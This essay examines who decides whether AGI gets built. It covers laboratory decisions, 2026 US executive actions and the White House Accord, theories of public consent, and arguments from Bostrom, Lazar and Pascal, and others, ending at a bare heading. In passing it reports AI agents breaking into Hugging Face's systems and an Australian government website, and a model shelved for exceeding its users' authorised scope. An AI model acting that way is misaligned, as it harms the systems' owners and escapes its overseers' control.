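# Public consent to building AGI: who decides now, how a public could decide, and what happens when laboratories act first

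## Who decides today whether AGI is built?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, such as writing software, analysing data or planning a project, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while some researchers care more about how quickly a system learns new skills. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

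Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 directing the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI". A proposal for a federal definition was due within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An official American document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern the chatbots that people already use.

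The companies that train the most capable models are called laboratories, although they are large businesses. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing, and later training shapes how it behaves. The company can then deploy the model internally, which means that staff use it for their work, including AI research, before it is released to the public or without it ever being released.

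Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A partial form already exists. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement but may soon be able to.

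Amodei has also said publicly that he lacks a mandate for any of this. In an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make the decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). The interview appears to have aired on Sunday 16 November 2025, since Quartz mentions a Sunday-evening broadcast and Fortune's story is dated the next day. Townhall (2026) misdated it to November 2026 when the clip circulated again a year later.

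The Townhall commentator's answer to Cooper was that no one elected the two men and no one should have. In the commentator's view, they answer to the market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. How much either one constrains them depends on the decision.

### Five decisions, and who takes them

"Building AGI" covers at least five decisions: whether to pursue AGI at all, whether to start a particular training run, whether to use the resulting model inside the company, whether to release it, and how fast to move from one model to the next.

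Nobody outside the companies had to approve the pursuit of AGI. Their founders decided on it when they set up the laboratories (Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021), and boards and investors renew that decision whenever they commit more money. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Sums like that make it harder to turn back. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* puts Anthropic's reported spending commitments on computing at $518 billion or more over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported, which suggests that he expects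 public shareholders to complicate those decisions. A legislature could ban the pursuit altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they were still pressing for in late November, according to Common Dreams.

Executives at AI companies decide when training runs start and stop. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could drop the pledge without anyone else's agreement because it had made the pledge on its own.

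OpenAI, by contrast, paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the stage that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it came after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused both training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

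On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He said that no incident had forced the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January did not satisfy him. The company itself therefore judges when it is ready to proceed. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay. But one day's price is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how investors would react if the company cancelled a model.

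The US government had no law written specifically to let it stop any of these runs. CBS noted at the time of the interview that Congress had not required commercial developers to test for safety. A year later, the Common Dreams opinion piece complained that there was also no licensing requirement or authority to halt dangerous work. The EU's AI Act and some state laws do impose duties on developers.

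Outsiders see least of the decision to deploy a model internally. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) noted that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order's policy section commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). But the 30 days count back from release, so a laboratory could use a model for its own research for months before the access period begins. During those months customers, who are supposed to provide market discipline, cannot reject the model because it has not been offered to them.

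The limited restraint that exists comes from inside the laboratories. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. His plan would also require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" because the industry could still come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

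Companies also decide first whether to release a model. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, but WPXI's account mentions only the training delay, so the claim needs confirmation.

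The US government has shown that it, too, can stop a model from being used. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, it had to switch both models off for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The letter gave no specifics, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

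The episode suggests that the state can intervene. Officials took two commercial models offline within hours, and the ban also covered some internal use. But they used a power over foreign access, which is an odd way to judge whether a model is safe, and they gave no public reasons that anyone could contest. Because an elected government made the decision, it had more democratic legitimacy than the laboratories' own decisions, but the public still had no part in it.

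Nobody decides the overall pace; each laboratory sets its own while watching the others. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They had reason to worry, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Trump refused.

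Both companies now say that the pace should not be left to each laboratory, but they disagree about who should set it. Altman wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become, but he and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on thresholds of capability and cross each one only after showing adequate safeguards. To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that their essay assigns governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from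 techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Amodei wants the law to let public agencies or licensed testers block training or deployment. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, agrees with much of the plan but doubts Amodei. He pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. If he is right, the laboratories are also helping to decide how far anyone else may overrule them.

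### The White House Accord

The federal government responded to the summer's incidents mainly with a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the commitments, in which each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Under the commitments, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

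The accord could do some good. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, and a board committee with a direct line to the safety teams might have heard those warnings. But the accord does not change who makes any of the five decisions. It is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Trump calls it "morally binding". Business Standard notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The four layers include no capability level at which training must stop, no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no penalty.

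The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

### Input, control and consent

Some critics call this arrangement a failure of consent. In a column for the Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology and society, as saying that six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". That charge is easier to assess if we separate three things that companies and politicians tend to treat as one.

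Public input is views gathered from the public that the decision-maker is free to ignore, such as a laboratory's survey of its users. Democratic control exists when the public or its representatives set the agenda and can bind the developer, including by refusing. Collective consent is authorisation given for a whole public, by a procedure that this public accepts. Control can exist without consent. The June directive was an act of control by an elected government, but nobody had asked the public whether to authorise or forbid Fable 5.

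Collective consent must be informed, free to refuse, given before the act, binding and revocable. Anthropic's prospective investors illustrate the first two conditions. According to Reuters, as relayed by Basu, the company warned them in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They could read this and decide not to invest. People who never considered buying shares face the same risk without having received a prospectus, and they have no way to decline.

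Timing matters because the five decisions come in sequence. Approval at the moment of release comes after the training run and perhaps after months of internal use, so it can count only as consent to release. Consent is binding if the developer must follow the public's answer, even when that answer is no. Altman's appeal to society has so far lacked this condition. Consent is revocable if the public can withdraw it when the facts change. In February the power to revoke lay with the developer instead, when Anthropic withdrew its promise and the people the promise was meant to protect had no say.

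Sidley wants a vote on AI but admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". The ballot is hard to write partly because it would have to cover several separate questions. A voter might welcome a model's release as a medical assistant but oppose letting the laboratory use it to build a successor, and could express neither view on a ballot that asked only about "AI".

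## Why would building AGI need the public's consent?

Most new products don't need the public's permission. The first spreadsheet, for example, went on sale without a vote. Anyone who thinks AGI should need the public's consent has to explain why it is different. The usual reasons are that AGI could kill people who never agreed to the risk, that it would affect nearly everyone, and that it would give a few companies power over everyone else. Someone who doesn't believe AGI could cause extinction can reject the argument about risk and still accept the one about power.

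### Imposing a risk on everyone

The argument from risk runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk of death without a justification that holds for each of them.
2. Building AGI exposes everyone alive to such a risk.
3. A developer cannot settle on its own whether the justification holds.
4. Therefore, a developer may not build AGI until the people at risk have authorised it.

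Premise 1 is hard to state precisely. Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk of harm as well as a right not to be harmed, but that attempts to spell out the first right run into well-known puzzles. The main problem is that almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. A driver on the way to buy milk might kill a cyclist. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against such risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that an ethics based on rights can't treat the risks as unimportant either. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has found a credible way to derive a probability below which risks can be ignored, and it is implausible to set such a cut-off without considering the benefits.

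In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that everyone starts with a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can give way if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Driving passes this test reasonably well. A driver endangers a cyclist, but the cyclist drives on other days, so both benefit from the system.

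AGI fits the test less well. A laboratory's shareholders would collect much of the profit, while people who own no shares and have never used a chatbot would face the same chance of dying. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, which people more or less choose, with societal risks, such as those of a liquefied natural gas plant, which others tend to impose on them. AGI is clearly a societal risk. Even so, a laboratory could promise cures and wealth for everyone, and if the promises were good enough, it might meet Hansson's condition without a vote, because the condition concerns fairness and advantage. Consent becomes relevant only with premise 3, when we ask who gets to judge whether the arrangement is fair and the advantage real.

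A developer is a poor judge of whether the risk of building AGI is worth taking, even if it is honest and its staff would die along with everyone else. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder modeled the decision mathematically and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Binder calls any such estimate very speculative, but his result undermines the common reassurance that developers will be careful enough because they have as much to lose as the rest of us.

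For premise 2, suppose there is a 1% chance that AGI kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million, slightly fewer than the population of Germany. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the maximum tolerable risk to a member of the public from a large industrial plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A 1% risk of death from AGI would be a hundred times that limit, or ten times the limit each year if spread over a decade. The limit also applies to the risk to one person living near one plant, whereas an AGI catastrophe would kill many people at once, including rescuers and regulators.

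The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from watching many valves, and nobody has watched an AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes probabilities like the valve's, which people can treat as known, from experts' estimates for a new type of component. It also warns that our knowledge of unique complex systems, such as the climate or the world economy, is severely limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard disaster as almost certain. Sceptics doubt the premise, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term AGI and made it central to their marketing. Nobody knows which probability to use, and the expected deaths range from 800 million at a 10% risk to 8,000 at one in a million.

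This uncertainty weakens any claim that the risk is definitely 1%, but it doesn't entitle developers to choose the number themselves. Any argument from them that the risk is negligible would also have little credibility, since some of them have told investors that it could be existential.

### Having a stake in the decision

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He started from the problem that a people cannot vote on who belongs to the people, because somebody must already have decided who may vote. His solution was to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, since nobody knows in advance which option will win. Goodin accepted that this would give nearly everyone in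 the world a claim to a say on nearly everything.

The argument for public consent is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and building AGI would affect everyone. The second premise is hard to dispute if the laboratories are even partly right about what they are building. According to the Daily Maverick, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a political version of this argument at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, when he said that AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".

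The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it is more doubtful. Being affected, even badly, usually doesn't entitle someone to a vote. A new bakery can ruin the old one across the street, yet the old baker gets no vote on whether it opens. A defender could reply that the new baker has a right to compete for customers but not to endanger lives. The case for public consent would then depend mostly on the argument from risk.

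A narrower version counts only effects on basic interests such as survival, livelihood and political standing. That excludes the bakery and includes a machine that could do most paid work. It also includes a central bank's interest rates, which can cost people their jobs and which no public votes on. The difference is that legislatures set up central banks, give them their mandates and can change those mandates. A say, in other words, can mean the power to create and overrule whoever decides. No legislature has given a laboratory a mandate to build AGI. (How to count people who live outside the deciding country is a separate problem.)

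### Power without a mandate

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, would object to companies building AGI without the public's consent even if it turned out to be perfectly safe. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) starts from the idea that in a democracy people govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could disrupt economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention, and a company's board of directors cannot represent everyone whose life would change. Lazar and Pascal conclude that guardrails are necessary but insufficient, and that democracies also need to give a "greenlight", a decision on whether to build AGI at all.

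Lazar and Pascal are particularly critical of the consultations that laboratories run. "Democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", they write, because whoever invites the input has already set the agenda and chosen where input is welcome. In their example, the public's interest in how a company obtains and filters training data will predictably conflict with the return on investment. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, they expect the company to put returns first, whatever its legal structure. They would add a well-funded public developer that worked purely in the public interest, alongside democratic oversight of private developers.

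They also want the decision made early. If AGI is better than people at most cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at governing too, so clubs, workplaces and agencies will be tempted to hand that work over. People might first let it enforce their rules, then write them, and eventually set their priorities. In *AGI and Democracy*, a later version of the essay, Lazar and Pascal call this "an absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". They argue that keeping a human supervisor for critical moments wouldn't solve the problem, because decades of research on automation show that people fail to use the controls they have. This is a forecast, and courts and legislatures might guard their powers more closely than Lazar and Pascal expect. But if it is roughly right, the public may be unable to make the decision once AGI has arrived.

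Their argument is weakest where it allows for consent through representatives. Elected governments know what the laboratories are doing and let them continue, and the American president has openly refused a slowdown. This is arguably a form of authorisation, but at best a weak one. Voters can remove a president, but they cannot tell from a legislature's silence what it has approved or on what conditions. The argument therefore makes a good case for an explicit decision by accountable people, but it doesn't show that the decision has to be a referendum.

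In November 2026, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, told Dario Amodei that any legitimate democratic process for governing AI "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place". Lovely was replying to Amodei's response to an Axios report. Axios had reported that executives outside Anthropic were pushing back against a view, common inside the company, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held that view and said that his essays had constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI.

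Lovely supports his case with Amodei's own statements. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution that sets the values of Anthropic's model, but not yet, because legislatures are slow. In September, he wrote that society must have a say in how AI "is used", and told CBS that he could imagine some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Yet he has also written that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as next year. On that timetable, the technology could be finished well before the oversight exists.

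Lovely asked Amodei whether the American public, or any public, would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour, and whether a citizens' assembly or a referendum would ever permit recursive self-improvement. Amodei had not replied when Lovely published. Lovely is sure that the public would say no, but polls can only partly test that prediction. His point about where the process should start doesn't depend on the prediction being right. If the public is free to refuse AGI, it must also be free to approve it, and Lovely would have to accept that decision.

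Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that solving alignment would not settle whether to build AGI, because the danger comes from general intelligence itself and even a well-aligned AGI would inherit it. He notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans, after roughly 300,000 years, already face existential risks of their own making. This comparison is a weak guide to policy, since we can learn little about the next twenty years of AI from the survival of horseshoe crabs, and Klotz himself doesn't ask researchers to abandon the field. A Vox columnist raised a more immediate worry, that a perfectly aligned "AI god" might leave people too little room for choices of their own. Even with better engineering, people would still have to decide whether they want to live that way.

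### Why each person cannot have a veto

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even if everyone else favors the operation. If building AGI required the same consent from every person, nobody could build it. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and a single refusal would be enough to stop it.

Giving each person a veto could also impose a ban on people who have not consented to one, such as someone with a fatal illness who hopes that AGI will find a cure. If every outcome needs everyone's agreement, neither building AGI nor refraining is permissible, and people end up with whichever option is the default.

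Collective authorisation requires people to agree on how to decide, even if they disagree about the outcome. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* treats a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding issues of public concern as central to democracy. People who lose a vote under such a procedure have had the same standing as those who won, and they can try to reverse the result. But because others outvoted them, some will bear a risk they voted against.

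That is a real drawback. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* warns that calls for democracy can conceal a plan to discover the "true" values of the majority and push minorities into going along. This warning applies most clearly when a majority wants to write its moral views into a model that everybody uses, because people could instead have different models or settings. But a decision on whether to build AGI applies to everyone. Whichever way it goes, some people will live with an outcome they opposed, and it is hard to see why a company's executives should be the ones to impose it.

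### The case for leaving the public out

The popularity of chatbots shows that people find them valuable, but it is little evidence that the public consents to building AGI. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up, but they were agreeing to use a chatbot. The Prindle Institute, which publishes on applied ethics, notes that "consent has a subject, scope and duration": lending somebody a car for an errand doesn't authorise every journey. Similarly, a parent who asks a chatbot for a shopping list hasn't approved a project to outthink the human race. Many people also use these tools because their employers or competitors do, and people who never use them haven't agreed to anything.

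The objection from markets is stronger. The Townhall commentator calls the free market "a different form of democracy", in which people show what they want by what they buy, even when they tell pollsters something else. This is largely right for ordinary products, but the price of an AI subscription leaves out the danger to everyone else. A customer gets the whole benefit of a better coding assistant and bears about one eight-billionth of any extinction risk that the purchase helps to finance, so it can make sense to buy the product while hoping that nobody builds its successors. Economists call such an effect on others an externality, and they don't generally expect markets to deal with it unaided. Markets also rely on customers to abandon a product after it fails, which they can't do if the failure kills them.

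Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave a more general defence in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should let people experiment with new technologies by default and deal with problems if they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Requiring permission does harm that is easy to miss, because nobody can point to the medicine or the company that was never created. Thierer's rule works well for most software, and it explains why the public shouldn't expect to vote on every new chatbot.

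Whether the rule allows AGI to be built depends on what counts as a compelling case for an exception. If that requires proof, nobody can supply it before AGI exists. If serious warnings from the developers themselves are enough, they have already given them. Thierer's preference for fixing problems later also assumes that people will still be around and able to fix them. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty app, but it is the point in dispute with AGI, so the burden of proof cannot rest only on the people who are worried.

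Another objection is that voters don't know enough. The Townhall commentator argues that fear tends to outweigh everything else, that a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing, and that most people can't imagine what doesn't exist yet. He distinguishes legitimacy, which a vote can supply, from competence, which he says an economy runs on.

Voters can decide whether AGI should be built without being able to choose a training method, just as they can decide whether their country should have nuclear power without being able to design a reactor. Experts can't claim much competence at predicting AGI, because their estimates are so far apart. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A layperson who distrusts a confident estimate may therefore be reasoning well. In *AI Rule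 and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue objects to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for a different reason, because it would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement however good the rulers' decisions were.

The Townhall commentator also concedes that democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches". This weakens his case, because if AGI would give its owners unprecedented power, then by his own standard the decision whether to build it belongs to voters.

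In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) rejects the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that broader participation doesn't answer any real need for legitimation, duplicates existing governance, and consumes resources, which leads to injustices. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted, so it creates oversights and moral problems of its own, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the demand.

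These objections are strong against a plan to consult citizens on every dataset and product launch. People with spare time would dominate the meetings, and everyone else would be too busy to follow them. Even *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), which also aims to make AI democratically legitimate, warns that broad participation could be costly, cumbersome and a heavy burden on citizens, and proposes indirect oversight instead.

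The decision whether to build AGI comes up rarely and matters enormously, so the expense of asking people weighs less than it would for other decisions. The duplication objection assumes that a public body already has the power to decide, and in the United States no law was written to give one that power. The need for legitimation is clearer when a company sets out to change everyone's working and political lives than when it adjusts a product. Himmelreich doesn't want to leave everything to the companies either. He would democratise AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency with a clear mandate from a legislature and the authority to refuse could satisfy both him and most of the people he criticises.

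In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments about "democratizing AI" that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They also observe that people still disagree about what the term means, which accounts for much of the dispute. For example, someone who opposes endless consultation and someone who supports a single binding decision may not disagree at all.

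### People who would die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection is harder to answer, because it uses the same arithmetic as the argument from risk. Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that building it is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. That condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, so the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction equal about 470 days of deaths from all causes. If superintelligence could end ageing and disease, delaying it by sixteen months would result in roughly as many deaths as would be expected from taking the 1% risk.

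His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the same reasoning would give a limit of one in three.

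Since the real choice is often between launching now and launching later, Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. In the basic version, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. Suppose that each year of research removes 10% of the remaining risk. Starting from a 20% risk, the formula gives a wait of about eight months; from 50%, about nine years; from 1%, none at all.

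In a more elaborate version, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He then often finds it best to move quickly towards AGI and pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. But he thinks waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, even without AGI.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, so his calculations leave out the loss of all future generations. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that other important factors affect which timeline is best overall, and in the paper itself he disclaims support for any particular policy. Readers can easily miss those caveats. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper for his newsletter, he used the heading "Superintelligence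 could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*), which is more than Bostrom claims.

One reply is that killing people differs from failing to save them. A right not to be put at risk protects healthy people from a developer without obliging the developer to invent cures for sick people. Many people find this distinction compelling, but those who judge actions only by their results will reject it, and patients who would die during a pause in development may reject it too.

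Bostrom's own analogy provides a better reply, because a surgeon must consult the patient even when the operation is a good bet. A heart patient hears the odds, asks whether a more skilful surgeon might be available next year, and then decides. With AGI, the surgeon has a financial interest in operating, has told other people about the danger, and is preparing to operate on everyone in the waiting room at once.

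His model also shows why one person cannot answer for another. In it, the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time left, while the young and comfortable can wait for better odds. He adds that stated preferences may not follow this pattern, since a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's prospects than her own. No formula can settle how much weight her wishes should have against a healthy student's, and a laboratory has no special authority to decide that political question.

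Bostrom does establish that refusing AGI has victims too. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong: research might move to less scrupulous countries or into the military, chips and algorithms might keep improving until a sudden leap became possible, and a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. If the people with influence over the launch were always those who had time to wait, each new group could find its own reasons to delay. A public that says no to AGI would therefore need to set a date for asking again, and make sure that people with little time left have a say in that decision.

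## How do laboratories create facts before the public can respond?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Later generations knew about the accidents, congestion and fumes, but people had already built cities around driving.

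Collingridge advised people to favour technologies whose mistakes they can detect early and correct easily. His dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a developer can make it worse by rushing to the stage where change is difficult. The developer then creates an accomplished fact, a change that narrows what the public can still decide or makes refusal harder.

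Laboratories can change the situation before the public can respond. They can release products that millions of people come to rely on, commit money that is hard to withdraw, publish model weights, keep knowledge inside the company and present AGI as inevitable. If AGI replaces most workers, it could also take away the public's bargaining power. Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others.

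### Release and mass use

People who try a new chatbot begin to arrange their work and private lives around it. Nobody would have missed the chatbot before its release, but any restriction afterwards takes something away from people who can complain.

Around half of Australia's adults now use ChatGPT, according to Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust*. Healthdirect, a public health information service, is responding with its own AI assistant, which can pass people on to a nurse. Its chief executive, Bettina McMahon, said that the service's job "isn't to talk them out of that" but to make the habit as safe and reliable as possible. This is a sensible response to people who already type their symptoms into a chatbot, but it means that a public health service is adapting to a practice that no public body approved.

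Withdrawing a model is technically easy if the company runs it on its own computers, as Anthropic showed when it shut down two models in June 2026. Users' objections are the greater obstacle. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, so a company can withdraw even a popular model, at least when its users have a replacement.

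### Sunk capital

Once investors have paid for data centres, they would lose money if the public refused AGI, and construction workers and suppliers would lose work. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 also gave anyone whose savings or pension fund holds the shares a financial interest in AGI going ahead.

Governments have their own reason to want the investment in AI to pay off. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that rich countries have promised pensions and healthcare that they can't afford without faster growth. In the United States, the unfunded promises come to $79.5 trillion over 75 years, nearly all for Social Security and Medicare, the programmes for retired people. Carvalho concludes that policymakers would not contain AI even if they could, because they see it as the way to pay for these promises.

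Australia offers a small test of that prediction. OpenAI (2025) launched a national programme there to support AI infrastructure and train workers, and by October 2026 it was involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. That month, the company had to apologise to Australian parliamentarians because one of its models had broken into a government website. The government wanted American AI investment, which gave it a reason to be lenient, but it still ordered a review of the breach and later announced a safety regulator.

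Refusing a technology costs more once money has been sunk into it, but a country can still refuse. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and then, after a referendum, never switched it on. A data centre would be easier to salvage than a nuclear plant, since its chips can run existing AI models or other heavy computing. The owners would still lose the extra profits they expected from AGI, and they would probably lobby hard for compensation.

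### Published weights

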